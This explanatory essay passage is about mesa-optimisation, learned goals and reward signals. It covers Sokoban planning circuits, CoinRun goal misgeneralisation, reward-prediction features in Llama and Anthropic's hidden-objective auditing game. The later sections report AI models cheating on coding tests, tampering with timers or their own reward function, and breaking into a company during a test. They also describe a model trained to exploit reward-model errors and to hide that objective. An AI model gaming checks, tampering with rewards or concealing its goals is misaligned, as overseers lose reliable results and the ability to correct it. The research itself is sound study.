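A year later, members of the same group described much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, which are the activations it computes for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high activation on a square meant that a box or the agent would later move off it in a particular direction. Some path channels covered roughly the next ten moves and others covered the moves after that, so the network could store two different pushes that would start from the same square at different times.

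They tested their labels by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't only due to the number of channels erased.

To build a route, the network first activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets. Learned connections then extend each piece of path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative activations, which stop a path from running through them.

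These negative activations also let the network abandon a bad route. In one large level, the path growing back from the target reached a fork and took the branch that went straight on, which ended at a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back along the branch and weakened it. The path then grew along the other branch and met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same edit prevented this kind of pruning in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

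The results so far could be explained by a single plan that grows and gets pruned. A level with two equally good routes provided evidence that the network considers more than one plan. The network began by activating both routes, down then right and right then down. Connections between the channels made each direction suppress the other at the box's square, and within two steps only the slightly stronger route was still active. With these connections cut, both routes stayed active.

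This is selection on a small scale by Demski's criteria. The options are the routes that the network has started for a box, their evaluations are the strengths of their activations, and the network chooses between them by suppression. But it compares partial routes at individual squares. Nobody has found a score for a complete solution to a level, or a list of solutions from which the network picks the best. The whole agent is also a controller. After each move, the new picture of the board removes the step just taken from the plan, and the network keeps revising the rest. Demski described this nesting of a search inside a controller, although the search here is much less tidy than a chess program's.

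### What the network uses to evaluate a route

The network receives only a picture of the board, not its reward, so whatever it uses to compare routes must come from its own activations. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path activations to a value function because targets produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and both spread along the paths.

The likeness is incomplete. The external reward has no bonus or penalty for reaching a wall, so a negative activation there represents a rule of the game rather than something bad in itself. The external reward also subtracts 0.1 for each step, so an accurate value would be lower for a longer route, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations don't reflect length at all.

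The network still usually takes the shorter route because it finishes building that route first, which has the same effect as a penalty for length. If every path grows by one square from each end per operation, a route of 7 squares is complete after four operations. A route of 13 squares would need seven, and by then the shorter route has already suppressed it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on a level with a longer and a shorter route. They started it with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one because it arrived with a higher activation. Based on length alone, this choice adds 0.6 in step penalties. When they left three squares of the longer route undrawn and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

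The connections also favour some directions over others, which breaks ties for reasons unrelated to reward. The network's training method requires a separate output that estimates future reward. The network probably computes this estimate by counting the squares on the planned path, but there is no sign that it uses the estimate to choose a path.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network proves that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk at the ICLR 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimizer model organism", a simple specimen for others to study, and more cautiously credit it with "sort of a value function". The claim is fair as far as search goes, but weaker on the other half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective.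 The network represents the targets, and paths to them get positive activation, but its preference for short routes isn't represented anywhere and is only a side effect of how it builds them. Shah had expected this kind of mixture of goals and abilities.

The result also counts against a strong version of the case for heuristics. The network has only nine layers of computation per run, and it uses much of that to extend routes, some of which it then discards. Gradient descent found the mechanism for choosing between directions early, within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more networks that they trained from different starting weights.

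These conditions were favourable to search, however. The network applies the same local operation to every square, and a route in Sokoban is a chain of neighbouring squares, so one small set of connections can extend paths anywhere on the board. The network also has memory, which Hubinger and colleagues had listed as one thing that makes search easier. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without memory and in one trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man, but nobody has analysed those networks in the same detail. Even for the main network, the researchers can't explain what determines when it leaves one box to move another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan needlessly.

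### Search in written reasoning

Language models can compare options more openly, by writing them down. Models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare how the Sokoban network revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself partway through a solution.

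A model asked for the fastest train might list three connections, note that they take 50, 35 and 40 minutes, and recommend the second. Its text contains a set of options, an evaluation of each and a choice. Writing lets a model with a fixed number of layers search for longer, because each word it writes allows another run through the network. So Vendrov's argument about a fixed budget is much weaker when a model can write before it answers.

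The benefit of making several attempts at a problem depends on how well the model evaluates them. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent attempts include at least one right answer 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). A model that can recognise a right answer gets nearly all of that benefit, while one that picks at random stays at 20%. One participant in a discussion of the o-series therefore expected this kind of search to work well on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

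This only partly fits the 2019 definition, because training puts a mesa-objective into the model, whereas the criterion in the train example came from the user. The user could ask for the cheapest ticket next, and the same weights would search for that. Sometimes the developer wrote the search and the model only supplies the options, as when a program collects a hundred of the model's answers and has a proof checker pick one.

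The written comparison also may not determine the answer. A model might settle on the second train as soon as it reads the question, and then write a comparison that agrees. Researchers could test this by changing the 35 minutes in the text to 65 and letting the model continue, much as they edited the Sokoban network's plan. If the model now recommends the 40-minute train, it is using the written times, but if it still recommends the second, something else determined its choice. Even if the model passes, the test would show only how it chose among the three trains, not why it wrote down those three.

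Shah thinks the success of these models doesn't contradict his prediction. He had always expected systems to get better results by thinking for longer, and regards that as very different from containing an explicit goal that someone could find and replace without changing the search. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems to transform society will contain such a goal. Another participant replied that people can easily redirect such a search by changing the prompt or the program that checks the answers. Shah agreed, but pointed out that a new prompt redirects any chatbot, whether or not it reasons in writing.

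## Which signal trained systems follow when the two come apart

A training reward and a learned goal usually favour the same actions, so researchers have to test a system where the two favour different actions to find out which one it follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

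The agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent running right would touch an invisible coin by accident, and the trained agents touched the visible coin more often than that. They went for it much more reliably if just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Always running right would lose at most 2% of the reward in such training, but this was enough for training to favour going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Rohin Shah co-wrote, found that agents trained with coins scattered only over the last fifth of the level could also find them in the rest of it.

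Other games produced similar results. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues also built Matthew Barnett's game of keys and chests. They trained an agent where chests outnumbered keys two to one, then reversed the ratio. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, and occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

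All of these agents competently pursued something other than the reward, but their behaviour doesn't show that they had an internal reward. The networks had no memory, so they couldn't learn from any signal while they ran. A stored rule such as "go right and avoid obstacles" would be enough to explain what they did. The agents also didn't see their score, so moving the coin changed what they saw without giving them any evidence that they were now failing. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't address mesa-optimisation.

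*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and reports that it pursued the coin correctly. So a system can correct a wrong goal without seeing a reward, but in this case the designers had written the learning algorithm.

### A value estimate that the policy ignores

The CoinRun agents computed one signal related to reward. They were trained with an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated value. During training, the critic's prediction errors helped determine how the actor's weights changed. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

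To test whether the agent pursued a high value estimate, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that pursued a high estimate should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

Suppose the critic's estimate falls from 9 to 5 as the agent passes through. With a discount of 0.9, the prediction error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 9 = -4.5$. During training, an error like this would have made the agent less likely to repeat the step, but it has no effect on the actor once the weights are fixed. A researcher who took the critic's estimate for the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

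### Prediction errors in a language model

Language models can learn from rewards in their context window, so a reward signal inside them might do more than the CoinRun critic did. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for one in Meta's open model Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). In their first game, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to get a reward. The same choice in a given state always had the same result. The model played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds to give it some information. It often found the best policy, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

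Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the larger model. These are networks that represent a model's activations using a few features at a time. They compared the features with the prediction errors of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in those errors. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, the model earned less reward and its choices resembled the algorithm's less closely. Setting the feature least related to prediction error to zero didn't reduce the resemblance.

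In a second experiment, Llama read records of other agents learning to cross a small grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted the same moves less well when Demircan and colleagues replaced the real rewards with random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as copying patterns. Switching off four features that closely tracked prediction error made its predictions much worse, while switching off four unrelated features made little difference.

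These features track errors in predicting the external reward, and the model's behaviour at run time depends on them. It is less clear whether they drive learning. In the first game, Demircan and colleagues edited the activations just before each choice, so the edits may have disrupted the model's use of what it had already learned. A better test would switch the feature off only while the model reads the result of a move.

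Nothing in either experiment suggests that Llama had a reward of its own, because the prompt supplied the only rewards. A third experiment had no rewards at all. The model read a random walk through 15 named places, arranged in three groups of five, and predicted the next place. An algorithm can learn this layout from the error

$$\delta_t = \mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma M(s_{t+1}) - M(s_t)$$

where $M(s)$ lists how often the walk should visit each place after leaving from $s$, giving less weight to later visits. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ is a list with 1 for the current place and 0 for the others. It takes the position that reward has in the usual formula. One of Llama's features had a correlation of 0.60 with this error, compared with at most 0.18 for a simpler measure of surprise. Switching off the best-matching feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Even a perfect predictor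 would be right only about a quarter of the time, since most places have four neighbours. So a model can compute something very like a reward prediction error when its task contains no reward.

### Neurons that predict a right answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for similar signals in models that solve problems step by step. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The probe did about as well when they kept less than 1% of its inputs, which they call "value neurons". A neuron here is a single number in one layer's activations.

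Before the model had written anything, the probe was only modestly accurate at predicting whether the answer would be correct. Given one question that the model would answer correctly and one that it would get wrong, the probe could tell which was which 67% of the time, on average across four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50%, and predicting from the length of the question alone gave 62%. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

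A second probe predicted changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. To measure these changes, Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer several times. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 after it, the prediction error would be 0.5, ignoring the discount. They again found that a small set of neurons was enough to predict the changes, and called them "dopamine neurons". But they trained and tested this probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so the results don't show whether the neurons track smaller ones.

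Both signals predict external success. Xu and colleagues also tested whether one model needed its value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Repeating the test in one layer with other questions lowered accuracy on two more reasoning tests but hardly changed it on two tests of factual recall. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

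General damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because reasoning takes many steps and recall takes few. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps, and the edit reduces the chance of getting each one right from 99.9% to 98%. The chance of getting them all right falls from 95% to 36%, while accuracy on a one-step question falls by only about two percentage points. Xu and colleagues also warn that the neurons they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt much more than an estimate of success. A more informative test would be to lower or raise the estimate slightly and see whether the model abandons good lines of reasoning or persists with bad ones.

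The dopamine neurons improved performance when an outside program used them. The program had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. Because the program made these choices, the result doesn't show whether the models use the signal themselves. The CoinRun critic was also useful to the algorithm that trained the agent, but the finished agent didn't use it.

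### Whether trained systems seek reward

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system usually wouldn't take its reward without doing the task, even if it could. He describes an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the decisions the AI has just made, which are about rubbish. The AI may later learn that the button causes these changes, but no press has strengthened a decision to go after the button. If it wants rubbish in bins, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could replace that goal with another.

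One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, and an agent that wants reward will get a lot. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward, such as the doors' red colour in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. To argue that, Turner relies on a guess that agents form other goals before they learn what reward is.

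His own example of people gives some evidence against his view. In a footnote, he says that most people offered pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. In his test, a similar choice marks a reward optimiser. He isn't sure how pleasure relates to reward in the brain, so the example doesn't refute him, but it suggests that some learners come to care about something close to their reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones.

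The behavioral selection model (2025) from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a way to think about the disagreement. In this model, various motivations compete to influence a system's behaviour, and training strengthens those that lead to rewarded actions. These could include a desire for reward, or some other goal if the system earns reward to get through training and pursue that goal later. They could also include a mixture of habits and narrow drives that produces rewarded actions in the situations encountered during training.

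Which motivation ends up with more influence over a trained model depends on which motivations exist at the start and on whether training includes cases where they earn different rewards. Developers rarely know either. Suppose a desire for reward starts with 1% of the influence over a coding model, and a mixture of habits has the other 99%. If both earn the same reward, their shares don't change. But suppose the desire for reward also leads the model to exploit a few faulty tests, and the extra reward increases that desire's influence relative to the habits by 1% in each round of training. After 500 rounds, it would have about 59% of the influence.

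Language models have begun to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into their code. Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that such models are finding unintended ways to do the task, not trying to change the reward itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and that later training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that standard training won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

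Some readers thought his distinction left out an important middle case. One suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to whatever earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model might tamper with the tests without any interest in the number the training algorithm receives. Another reader described an AI that had to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. It isn't obvious whether the timer is part of the reward function or only an input to it, like a camera. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. This could fit either a desire for reward or a desire to pass.

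### A model trained to please its reward model

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced a clearer example. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they gave a model a known objective so that other people could practise discovering it. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a separate network that imitates human judgements of the chatbot's answers. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want it.

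Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors, but never rewarded it for exploiting the other five.

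After the second stage of training, the model exploited the remaining errors considerably more often than before, which learning only 47 separate habits would not explain. It also responded to errors it first encountered in the prompt. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer.

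A model might adopt preferences that an article attributes to reward models just because it had become more suggestible. Marks and colleagues therefore also used articles that attributed such preferences to mathematicians, academic reviewers and other groups. A model that adopted a preference in 30% of answers when the article attributed it to reward models, and in 10% when the article attributed it to others, would score the difference, 20 percentage points. The scores were near zero before the second stage of training and rose during it. Models that went through the second stage without being trained on the invented documents showed much less of the behaviour, which fits Turner's later view that a model has to know about reward before training can teach it to seek reward.

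This model receives no reward while it writes a recipe. It acts on a belief about what an external evaluator prefers, and its behaviour changes when it reads something new about the evaluator. It therefore seems to have a represented goal that refers to the external reward, rather than an internal reward. Even that description may assume too much, because Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings, and a model following a general rule such as "do what reward models are said to like" would also pass their tests. The result does not contradict Turner's prediction, since the researchers supplied the belief and then rewarded the model for acting on it.

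They also trained the model to hide its objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the training data all found the invented documents and worked out the objective. One researcher took only 90 minutes, using a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to text about errors in reward models. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of work in total. It had noticed many of the model's odd habits, but couldn't rule out that someone had trained each one separately.

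### Telling an internal reward from a belief about the external one

Conversation alone is therefore a poor way to tell these possibilities apart. Experimenters need to change something that would affect one and not the other. The table compares a system driven by a fixed internal reward with one that acts on its beliefs about the external reward. The weights stay frozen in each test.

| Test | Fixed internal reward | Belief about external reward | Has anyone run it? |
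|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the displayed score | Behaviour stays the same, unless the internal reward copies the display | Behaviour follows the display | Partly: Demircan and colleagues randomised the rewards in records of other agents |
| Make a familiar cue lead to low scores, then allow time to learn | The system keeps pursuing the cue | It gives up the cue | Not in CoinRun, where agents had no memory and saw no score |
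| Tell the system that the scoring rule has changed | No immediate change | Behaviour changes at once | Yes: Marks and colleagues, in a model trained to respond |
| Raise the suspected signal after one particular action | The system comes to prefer that action | No lasting preference, if the signal is only a forecast | No: Demircan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues mainly switched signals off |

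The second test is the one in the maze with clicks. The last test needs a further check, because raising a prediction error could also make a system prefer an action. An experimenter can distinguish a reward from a prediction error by making the reward completely predictable. Suppose a bell always comes just before a reward of 1. At first the system expects nothing, so the reward produces a prediction error of 1. Once the system has learned what the bell means, its value estimate rises to 1 at the bell, and the prediction error when the reward arrives is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The reward term is still 1 every time. A signal that fades as the system learns is a prediction error, while one that doesn't fade could be a reward or just a record of the displayed reward. To rule out a record, the experimenter would have to show that the signal responds to something the displayed reward doesn't include.

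Researchers outside Anthropic can now try the second test on a language model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the audited model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). An experimenter could show the model a series of its own recipes, with a low score for every one that contains chocolate. If the model adds chocolate because it believes reward models score chocolate highly, enough low scores should make it stop. If it continues, chocolate may have become rewarding in itself, or adding it may be a habit. The experimenter would have to look for a signal inside the model to find out which.
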